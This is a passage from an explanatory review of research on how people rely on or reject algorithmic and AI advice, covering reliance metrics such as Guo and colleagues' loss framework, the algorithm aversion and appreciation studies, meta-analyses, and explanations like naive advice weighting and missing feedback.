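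Either ratio is easy to misread on its own. A person who switches at random in 60% of disagreements will have, on average, a relative AI reliance of 60% and a relative self-reliance of 40%. The two will add up to 100%, on average, at any rate of random switching, so only a total clearly above 100% shows that the person switches more readily when the algorithm is right.

Schemmer and colleagues asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's advice. Among the 100 participants who got the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues took the low AI reliance as a sign of severe under-reliance, and the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to the program's answer about 30% of the time when it was right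 and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch.

It is also doubtful that the participants were under-relying overall. The program normally judged 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it would be right on exactly half. The participants were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% after seeing the advice. Always following the program would have made them right 50% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues say that people who can't tell good advice from bad should go with whichever is more accurate on average, their own judgment or the advice. On these reviews, that was the participants' own judgment. They got a review wrong each time they rejected correct advice, but a general policy of following the program more would have made them less accurate on these reviews.

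A score that combines accepting right advice with overriding wrong advice can also rise when people get no better at telling the two apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that people became better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 100-case example, the person could go from 79 correct decisions to 82 by switching at random in 80% of the disagreements instead of 60%, without learning anything about when the algorithm fails.

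### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

The counts so far judge each decision by how it turned out, not by what the person could have known at the time. Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often each side is right in cases of each kind. The ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the algorithm's. The framework uses these quantities:

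- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the algorithm.
- The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the algorithm or always following the person's first answers, whichever is higher.
- The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case.
- *Reliance loss* is the benchmark minus the best score that anyone could get at the person's actual reliance level.
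- *Discrimination loss* is that best score minus the person's actual score.

The ideal decision-maker's own reliance level is the appropriate one. A person below it under-relies and a person above it over-relies.

In the example, the algorithm is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements, and so far nothing indicates which 25. The ideal decision-maker would follow it every time and score 85, so the appropriate reliance level is 100%. The baseline and the benchmark are both 85. The person's reliance level is 60%, and the best expected score at that level is 79 because the cases can't be told apart. All six lost cases are therefore reliance loss.

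Now suppose that a visible cue, such as a note that a scan is blurred, appears in ten of the disagreements. The person's first answer is right in eight of these ten, and the algorithm is right in 23 of the other 25. The totals are the same as before, but the ideal decision-maker can now follow the person when the cue appears and the algorithm when it doesn't. The benchmark rises to 60 + 8 + 23 = 91, and the appropriate reliance level falls to 25 out of 35, or about 71%.

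The person ignores the cue, carries on switching at random in 60% of disagreements, and still scores 79. That is now 12 below the benchmark. To divide up the loss, we work out the best possible score with 21 switches:

1. The best place for all 21 switches is among the 25 cases without the cue, where the algorithm is right 92% of the time. They produce 19.32 right answers on average.
2. In the other four cases without the cue, the person's own answer is right 8% of the time, which adds 0.32.
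3. In the ten cases with the cue, the person's own answer is right eight times.
4. Adding the 60 cases that both sides got right gives 87.64.

The reliance loss is 91 − 87.64 = 3.36 cases, and the discrimination loss is 87.64 − 79 = 8.64 cases. Before the cue appeared, the entire loss came from following the algorithm too rarely. With the cue, the person behaves the same way, but nearly three quarters of the loss now comes from following the algorithm in the wrong cases. To diagnose under-reliance, we therefore need to know what information the person had as well as how they behaved.

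The appropriate reliance level is also the best target only for someone who knows when to follow the algorithm. If the person still couldn't use the cue and switched at random in 71% of disagreements, they would score only about 80.7. They would score 85 by always following the algorithm, which is over-reliance by Guo and colleagues' definition.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. With the cue, that gap is 91 − 85 = 6, so the losses become 0.56 and 1.44. A total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline. Without the cue, the gap is zero, so the losses can't be scaled this way. The scores can also be payoffs instead of counts, to account for one kind of error being worse than the other.

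Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

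The results were different in an experiment by Lai and Tan, which also used genuine and fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' judgements. Always following the AI would have been nearly the best possible policy, but participants did worse than that whichever kind of explanation they saw.

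The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews, because there are no repeated cases to show how often each side is right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the answers in the data as if an ideal decision-maker could have predicted them. In the 100-case example, this would give a benchmark of 95, since at least one side is right in 95 cases. An inflated benchmark can make people look worse at choosing than they are. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

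### What researchers need to know

| Measure | Needs the person's judgement before the advice? | Needs the true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Yes | Only to find the best weight |
| Agreement fraction | No | No |
| Switch fraction or reliance level | Yes | Only to find the appropriate level |
| Traditional count of errors | No | Yes |
| Schemmer's two ratios | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Yes | Yes, along with the information available to the person |

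The judgement people make before they see the advice is often the hardest thing to get. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected it, but almost all used paid online workers or other non-experts. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include a separate human judgement before the AI gives its recommendation. The second radiologists in the Strasbourg experiment, for example, saw the boxes from the start, so their readings alone can't show which cancers they would have found unaided.

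Asking people for a first answer can also change what they do next, because they may become attached to it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, while others saw the algorithm's prediction straight away. The two groups were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. An experiment that always asks for a first answer may therefore understate how badly people misjudge how much to rely on an algorithm when they aren't asked to answer first.

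Researchers can avoid this problem by getting the first judgement from someone else, since Guo and colleagues treat the human adviser and the final decision-maker as separate roles. The British mammogram study already worked this way, so researchers can compare each pair's final decision with the first reader's and the AI tool's assessments without asking the pair to commit to an answer first.

Measures that depend on true outcomes run into the problem of selective labels again. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone and sends them to jail, nobody can tell which of Schemmer's four outcomes occurred.

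Guo and colleagues' framework applies only to choices between two answers, so it doesn't cover people who compromise between their own estimate and the algorithm's. The weight of advice measures such compromises, but it treats every estimate as a single number and leaves out how sure the person was. For probabilities, researchers can instead model how people update their beliefs when they see a prediction, as economists have done with radiologists.

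## Do people generally distrust accurate algorithms?

Many researchers use a simpler test for distrust: they offer people a choice between an algorithm's judgement and a person's, and count how many pick each. *Algorithm aversion* means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested for it in five experiments with 2,367 participants.

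### Betting on a person or a model

In three of the experiments, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw facts about real past students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. In the other two, participants ranked American states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

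Study 1 worked like this:

1. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and their results, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a control group saw nothing.
2. Everyone learned that ten more forecasts would count for money, at $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth.
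3. Before making those ten forecasts, participants chose whether their own or the model's would decide all ten payments.

In Study 2, all participants saw both sets of practice forecasts, and the researchers varied the payment rule. The airline experiments had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

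| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Business students | Oneself | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | Business students | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | Oneself | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
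| 4 | 354 | Business students | A stranger | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Watching a human make forecasts did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the human. Of the participants who saw both, 83% saw the model do better than the human. Even this group was less likely to choose the model than people who had seen none of its forecasts, although in Study 3a that difference was not statistically significant.

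The size of the effect varied. Calculated from the published test statistics, the correlation between seeing both sets of forecasts and choosing the model was −0.38 in Study 1 and −0.23 in Study 4. In the airline experiments, where the model outperformed people by much more, the correlations were only −0.12 and −0.15. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b to check Study 3a because some similar earlier experiments had produced weaker results. Among people in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

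These experiments show under-reliance, because choosing the model had the higher expected payoff in every group. Choosing one's own forecasts instead cost an average of 40 cents out of a possible $10 in Study 1, and 17 to 20 cents out of $1 in the airline experiments. Some individual choices were still reasonable. About one in six people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the human do at least as well as the model, and they could not have known this was a fluke.

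### Losing confidence after mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people who see an algorithm and a person make the same mistake lose confidence in the algorithm faster. In Study 1, people rated their confidence in the model at about 3.1 out of 5 if they had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 if they had. Their confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing the human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. This happened even though the model's mistakes were smaller on average.

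Some of the lost confidence was justified, though. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but the real figure was about 18%. People who watched only the model guessed 28%. Participants also overrated themselves. The control group expected 37% of their own forecasts to be that close, when only about 14% were, and people who watched only their own forecasts guessed 27%. So people did learn from their own errors, but their opinion of the model fell further, partly because it had started higher.

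In Study 3b, seeing both the model's forecasts and their own made people's estimates of the model's error less accurate. The control group guessed that the model would be off by 5.1 ranks on average and that they themselves would be off by 8.1, which was close to the truth. People who had seen both sets of forecasts put the model's error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. The smaller Study 3a did not show this change. On average, the people in Study 3b who had seen both sets still thought the model was better, yet many of them bet on their own forecasts.

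Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts also mattered. People in Study 2 who were paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than under the other payment rules, were more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model was about the same.

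### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in their experiments with identical advice under two labels. The advice was usually an average of many earlier participants' answers, and none of the participants had seen the adviser make mistakes. They gave more weight to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it:

| Task | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to "people" |
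|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the American charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how attractive someone would find a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight, with "people" being one other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Specialists did not expect the result for dating. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of decision-making, to predict it. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

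Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments gave an unexplained algorithm's advice roughly the weight that people give advice from a neutral or well-regarded human adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

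### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Logg and colleagues reran the airline task from Study 3a, using only the version in which nobody had seen any forecasts. Some of the 403 participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, as in the original. The rest chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Most participants in both groups chose the model, but the majority was smaller when the alternative was their own forecasts.

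| Alternative to the algorithm | Before people see its errors | After people see its errors |
|---|---|---|
| One's own forecast | 66% choose the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | Fewer choose it than among people who haven't seen its forecasts (Dietvorst and colleagues, Studies 1, 3a and 3b) |
| Another person's forecast | 88% choose the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | Fewer choose it than among people who haven't seen its forecasts (Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 4) |

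People were about equally confident in the model whether the alternative was their own forecast or a stranger's. The difference arose because they were more confident in their own forecasts. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, more people likewise chose the model over a stranger (Study 4) than over themselves (Study 1). Someone who rejects an algorithm in favour of their own judgement may therefore have too much faith in themselves and no particular dislike of algorithms.

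The other difference is whether people had seen the algorithm perform. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues note that later papers have still cited these experiments as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. The experiments are better evidence of how people respond after seeing an algorithm make errors.

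Different results apply to different real decisions, depending on the feedback people get. A radiologist who uses a cancer detection program every day will see many of its false alarms, but someone who consults a ten-year forecast of the world economy has to decide how much to rely on it long before any error appears.

### Experienced forecasters

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 national security professionals, most of them American government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed a person's weight and estimated the chances of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European Union government would impose sanctions by the end of that year in response to a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight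 to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source.

This reduced the professionals' accuracy. They forecast the events about as well as the online participants when the advice supposedly came from people, but worse when it supposedly came from an algorithm, since the online participants had taken more of that advice.

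The evidence is thin, however. It rests on three events, and the advice about one of them was poor. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but sanctions followed on 29 December 2016, so anyone who ignored the advice because they thought sanctions were likely was right to do so. The difference between the two groups' responses to the labels was also barely statistically significant. The professionals discounted human advice too, so the experiment shows resistance to advice in general more than aversion to algorithms.

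### What hundreds of experiments show on average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Meta-analyses of attitudes to AI usually express each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between people's average responses to the AI and to the human, divided by the typical spread of responses. Negative values here mean that people preferred the human.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 such results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average *d* was −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

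Zehnle and colleagues also found that responses to AI became less negative over time, particularly when people judged its competence or performance, and that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Aversion was weaker in more realistic experiments, and responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Another meta-analysis, *From tools to agents*, covered 287 results from more than 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

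These trends have at least two possible explanations. People may have become more comfortable with advice of the same quality, or they may have noticed that AI had improved. If AI did improve, some of the earlier reluctance may have been justified, because the systems were worse.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why experiments have produced conflicting results. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to require treating someone as an individual. They tested this with 442 results from 163 studies and 82,078 participants. On average, people preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans when either did not (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the studies covered 93 kinds of decision, including cancer diagnosis.

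The next table shows the four combinations after Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers. The last column gives the range in which they expect 80% of comparable new studies to fall.

| Does AI seem more capable? | Does the task seem to need a personal approach? | Average *d* | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
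| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The two conditions predict the average response well but the results of individual studies poorly. Even when both hold, a new study could easily find that people prefer humans. The 2025 meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a physical form. The two teams included different studies, and neither result reliably predicts how people will respond to a particular robot.

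### Judging advice and acting on it

People may respond differently to advice when they have to act on it. *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, by Jin, Yang and colleagues, found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to choose whether to accept a recommendation, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated what an AI or a human had produced. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives the example of health plans. People rate an AI's plan as highly as a human's when they don't have to follow it, but are more likely to adopt the human's.

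Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Surveys of whether people approve of AI advice may therefore overstate how many would take it.

This seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' results, since their participants had to act on the advice and still preferred the algorithm's. But Jin and colleagues also found that the preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. Guessing a stranger's weight is much less personally relevant than choosing one's own medical treatment.

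### A preference for people is not always a mistake

None of these averages measures how often people under-rely on accurate predictions. The studies that Qin and colleagues combined include experiments on news stories written by software, automated job interviews, restaurant robots and machines that make moral decisions. Someone who prefers a human interviewer has not necessarily rejected a more accurate prediction. They may want a chance to explain themselves, which is reasonable even if the software picks better employees.

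People avoid AI when it seems less capable than a human, but this doesn't show that they are making a mistake, because the finding is about how capable the AI seems rather than how accurate it is. Even if people favour AI and humans equally, they may not be using AI well, since the AI may be much better or much worse than the humans.

In one experiment, Logg and colleagues could say how much weight the advice deserved. They told 671 people that the advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 participants. An average of 314 guesses is normally so much more accurate than a single guess that the best policy is to adopt it outright, giving it a weight of about 1. Advice from one other person is likely to be about as accurate as one's own guess, so the best weight for it is 0.5.

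Participants in this experiment showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24, but they still relied on the algorithm far too little. The best weights were 1.00 for the algorithm and 0.50 for the person, so participants fell short by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

### Pensions and index funds

It can be hard to tell whether people follow financial advice from current AI too little. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 investment products. Part of their pay depended on how their investments performed in a simulation. Participants then saw one of two recommendations from 2024 OpenAI models and could change their choices. One recommendation was riskier, with a higher expected return, and the other was more cautious.

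After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they received. Participants who made changes went about halfway to the recommendation, with an average weight on the advice of 0.51. Including those who changed nothing, the average was 0.41. The difference between the two groups' average portfolios was 37% as large as the difference between the two recommendations. It would have been 100% as large if everyone had copied the advice.

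The fact that people kept more than half of their original plan does not clearly show under-reliance, because the two recommendations pointed in different directions and a cautious saver could sensibly reject the risky one. Following the riskier advice raised both expected return and risk, with no detectable difference in expected return relative to risk. Choi and colleagues also had no group that received human advice, and they say that the experiment is not a direct test of algorithm aversion.

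Some participants seem to have been overconfident, however. When asked after their decision, 27% said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it changed their portfolios about as much as everyone else, but they closed only 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Some of them may have formed the belief to justify a choice they had already made.

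*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a simpler investment choice, between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. This makes it easier to separate good reliance from bad. When an AI chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

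## Why do people reject predictions that would help them?

People lose confidence in an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, but this only partly explains why they reject accurate predictions. Some people choose their own forecast before seeing any of the algorithm's, and others do so even though they agree that the algorithm is more accurate on average. Doctors may also reject predictions because they are tired, staff because they have sat through many false alarms, and professionals because they fear lawsuits.

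Rejecting a helpful prediction is not always irrational. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) note in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that some people prefer human judgement without clear evidence about whether the algorithm performs better. They may be making a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong.

### Wanting an exact answer

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that people have *diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error*. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger to them than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. People who feel this way will risk some very bad forecasts for a better chance of a perfect one.

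Suppose an algorithm's temperature forecasts always miss by 4 degrees, while a person's forecasts are exactly right 30% of the time and miss by 7 degrees the rest of the time. The person's average error is 4.9 degrees, so the algorithm is more accurate. But if a listener's annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes an average annoyance of 2.0 and the person only 1.85, so the listener will prefer the person.

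Dietvorst and Bharti ran nine studies, with 4,820 participants, of why people reject algorithms' predictions. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes one set of experiments, in which participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's in tasks of varying uncertainty. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, its chance of a perfect forecast fell, as any forecaster's would, and participants became more likely to choose their own predictions. They did this even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

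In other experiments, participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to miss badly. A dislike of algorithms can't explain that choice. Researchers can test for this preference elsewhere by holding average error constant and varying the chance of an exact answer.

A person and a forecasting program can give different predictions even if they agree about how likely each outcome is. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 but with 5 as the most common result. Predicting 3.2 minimises the average squared error, but it will never be exactly right. Across 16 studies, participants tended to predict the most common outcome and to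 avoid impossible ones. Whether this preference is reasonable depends on the consequences of errors. It makes sense in a contest where only the exact answer wins. Sometimes the only thing at stake is the satisfaction of being right. But a shop that loses money on every unsold coat should care about large errors too.

People can be wrong about whether a person or an algorithm is more likely to be exactly right. When outcomes are spread symmetrically around a single most likely value, predicting that value gives both the smallest average error and the best chance of a perfect forecast. In that case, even someone who wants a perfect forecast should choose the best algorithm.

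Chicago Booth also reports a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal and stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. But an easier goal doesn't always increase reliance on algorithms, and in one of the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues it made participants less likely to choose the model.

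If wanting an exact answer is an important reason people reject algorithms, better technology won't remove that reason, because even the best possible forecasting method will rarely predict next year's share prices exactly. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that persuading people to use algorithms in inherently uncertain fields is "not a case of waiting until technology improves".

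### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight each time, whether or not they know something it doesn't. The researchers call this *naïve advice weighting*. People should instead depart from the algorithm's prediction when they have private information that matters and follow it otherwise.

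Suppose that a shop manager has to forecast sales of coats and hats, and a program predicts 200 of each. The manager guesses 100 coats, without any special knowledge. For hats, the manager guesses 300, because a school has just ordered 100 and the program has no record of the order. The manager then goes halfway between the two predictions both times:

| | Manager's guess | Program's prediction | Final forecast | Actual sales |
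|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 100 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Hats | 300 | 200 | 250 | 300 |

The manager relied too little on the program for coats and too much for hats. The average error is 50, and no other fixed weight would reduce it, because any reduction in the error on coats would increase the error on hats by the same amount. Following the program for coats and the manager for hats would have given two perfect forecasts.

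The average weight of advice would not show this problem. The best weights for the program were 1 for coats and 0 for hats, which average 0.5, the same weight the manager used.

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Naïve advice weighting increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Averaging is sensible for someone who can't tell what the algorithm has already taken into account, such as a manager who doesn't know whether the program has counted the school's order. In a second experiment, showing participants which kinds of information the algorithm used helped them decide when to depart from it, and cut their prediction error by 25%. At least some of the original error therefore came from not knowing what information the algorithm used.

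A related mistake is to treat two opinions as independent evidence when they are based on the same facts. If the manager and the program both forecast from last winter's sales, their agreement should not make the manager much more confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this *correlation neglect* and includes it in a mathematical model of when AI help improves or worsens human decisions.

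Researchers can distinguish naïve weighting from distrust by comparing how much weight people give the algorithm with and without private information. A person who distrusts the algorithm will give it too little weight even without private information. Someone who uses private information well will give the algorithm less weight only when they have such information, and a naïve averager will give it nearly the same weight in both cases.

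*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes another way to isolate private information, by asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for information that they have and it lacks. The manager would answer 0 for coats and 100 for hats. The paper proves that this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking people for a complete forecast, because human forecasts contain random error.

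### Never finding out who was right

A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer. A doctor who sends the patient home may learn nothing. De Véricourt and Gurkan, in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), show mathematically that this gap can prevent a doctor from ever discovering that a machine gives better advice. Their model works like this:

1. The doctor and the machine each form an opinion about whether a patient needs a biopsy.
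2. The doctor combines the two opinions and makes the best decision for that patient, giving the machine more influence the more likely it seems to be the better judge.
3. If the doctor orders a biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right. The doctor then updates their belief about the machine using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.
4. If the doctor doesn't order a biopsy, the belief stays the same.

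Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients need a biopsy. The doctor knows that the machine is one of two types, one better than the doctor and one worse, but not which:

| Type of machine | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the doctor | 45 of the 50 patients who need a biopsy | 95 of the 950 who don't |
| Worse than the doctor | 35 of the 50 | 190 of the 950 |

The machine is the better type. At first the doctor believes this and orders biopsies only for the patients it flags. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 45/35, or about 1.3. Each false alarm halves those odds, because the worse type produces twice as many. After 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms, the doctor has almost no confidence left in the machine. The machine also correctly cleared 855 patients, but this doesn't restore the doctor's confidence because the doctor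 never ordered the biopsies that would have confirmed those results.

The doctor goes back to ordering biopsies on their own judgement. Some of those patients turn out not to have needed one, as the machine had predicted. The doctor finally sees some of its correct all-clears and regains confidence in it. Then the doctor starts following the machine again, sees mostly false alarms, and loses confidence again.

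De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough. With the numbers above, the cut-off is about 23% of patients. If more patients than that need a biopsy, the doctor eventually becomes sure that the machine is better.

A machine that is less accurate than the doctor can also mislead the doctor. If the condition is common enough (more than about 44% of patients in this example), most of its flags are still correct. A doctor who follows the machine sees only the patients it flags, and may become certain that the machine is more accurate.

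ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) explains that someone who systematically overrides an algorithm may simply work in a setting that prevents them from learning how good it is. The doctor in this model, for example, has no prejudice against machines. However, the model leaves out one clue the doctor could use. The better machine flags 140 of every 1,000 patients and the worse one flags 225, so a very attentive doctor could learn something just by counting flags.

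The result is a proof about an idealised decision-maker, and we don't know how many real overrides come from missing feedback. Missing feedback can't explain the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, where participants saw the outcome of every practice forecast and many still rejected the better model. In a hospital, researchers could follow up the patients who didn't have biopsies and show doctors what they found. If the doctors then stopped overriding the better machine, missing feedback was probably why they had overridden it.

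### Believing that one's case is special

Patients may accept that an algorithm is accurate for most people but still doubt that it will be accurate for them. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) summarise experiments they published a year earlier. Participants were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a comparable human, and were willing to pay more to switch from the AI to the human than from the human to the AI.

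In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose among three healthcare providers that differed in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%), price ($20, $40 or $60), and whether they were human or AI. The researchers estimated that whether the provider was human mattered most to participants, followed closely by accuracy and distantly by price. The preference for humans varied so widely (its standard deviation was nearly twice its average) that some participants probably preferred the AI.

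Participants in these experiments preferred the AI when it outperformed the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed this out in objecting that other researchers sometimes cite the experiments as if accuracy made no difference. Longoni and colleagues agreed that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh the preference for a human, but claimed that people respond less to an AI's better performance than to the same improvement in a human.

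Longoni and colleagues attribute people's reluctance to accept medical care from an AI to *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that it will overlook what is distinctive about a patient. The best evidence is that the reluctance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the patient, and when participants were considering care for somebody else. It also disappeared when a human oversaw the AI's decisions, but this is weaker evidence because people might welcome oversight for other reasons.

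The worry is reasonable for a patient with a rare condition that the AI's developers had little data on. It is less reasonable for patients in general, since most people can't be exceptions. It is also hard to justify worrying more for oneself than for others. If an AI handles unusual patients badly, other people have as much reason to avoid it, although we know more about our own peculiarities than about theirs. Researchers could test whether the worry is justified by asking patients how unusual they think they are, then checking whether the AI makes more mistakes with those who feel most unusual.

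People may also think a whole task is unsuited to algorithms. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Taste is one example. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on friends rather than recommendation programs when choosing books, films and jokes. Relying on a friend can be sensible, because the friend may know things about your taste that aren't in the program's data, and the only measure of success is whether you enjoy the book.

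A task can seem subjective and still have a correct answer. How attractive one person will find another is a matter of taste, but that person's own rating shows whether a prediction was right. Logg and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to an algorithm than to people on this task, so subjectivity doesn't always produce aversion. Castelo and colleagues also found that people became more willing to use an algorithm when the researchers made the same task seem more objective. Because the algorithm and the task stayed the same, the impression of subjectivity was at least part of why people had been reluctant.

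### Too much faith in one's own judgement

Overconfidence in one's own judgement and distrust of the algorithm are hard to tell apart, because they can lead to the same decision.

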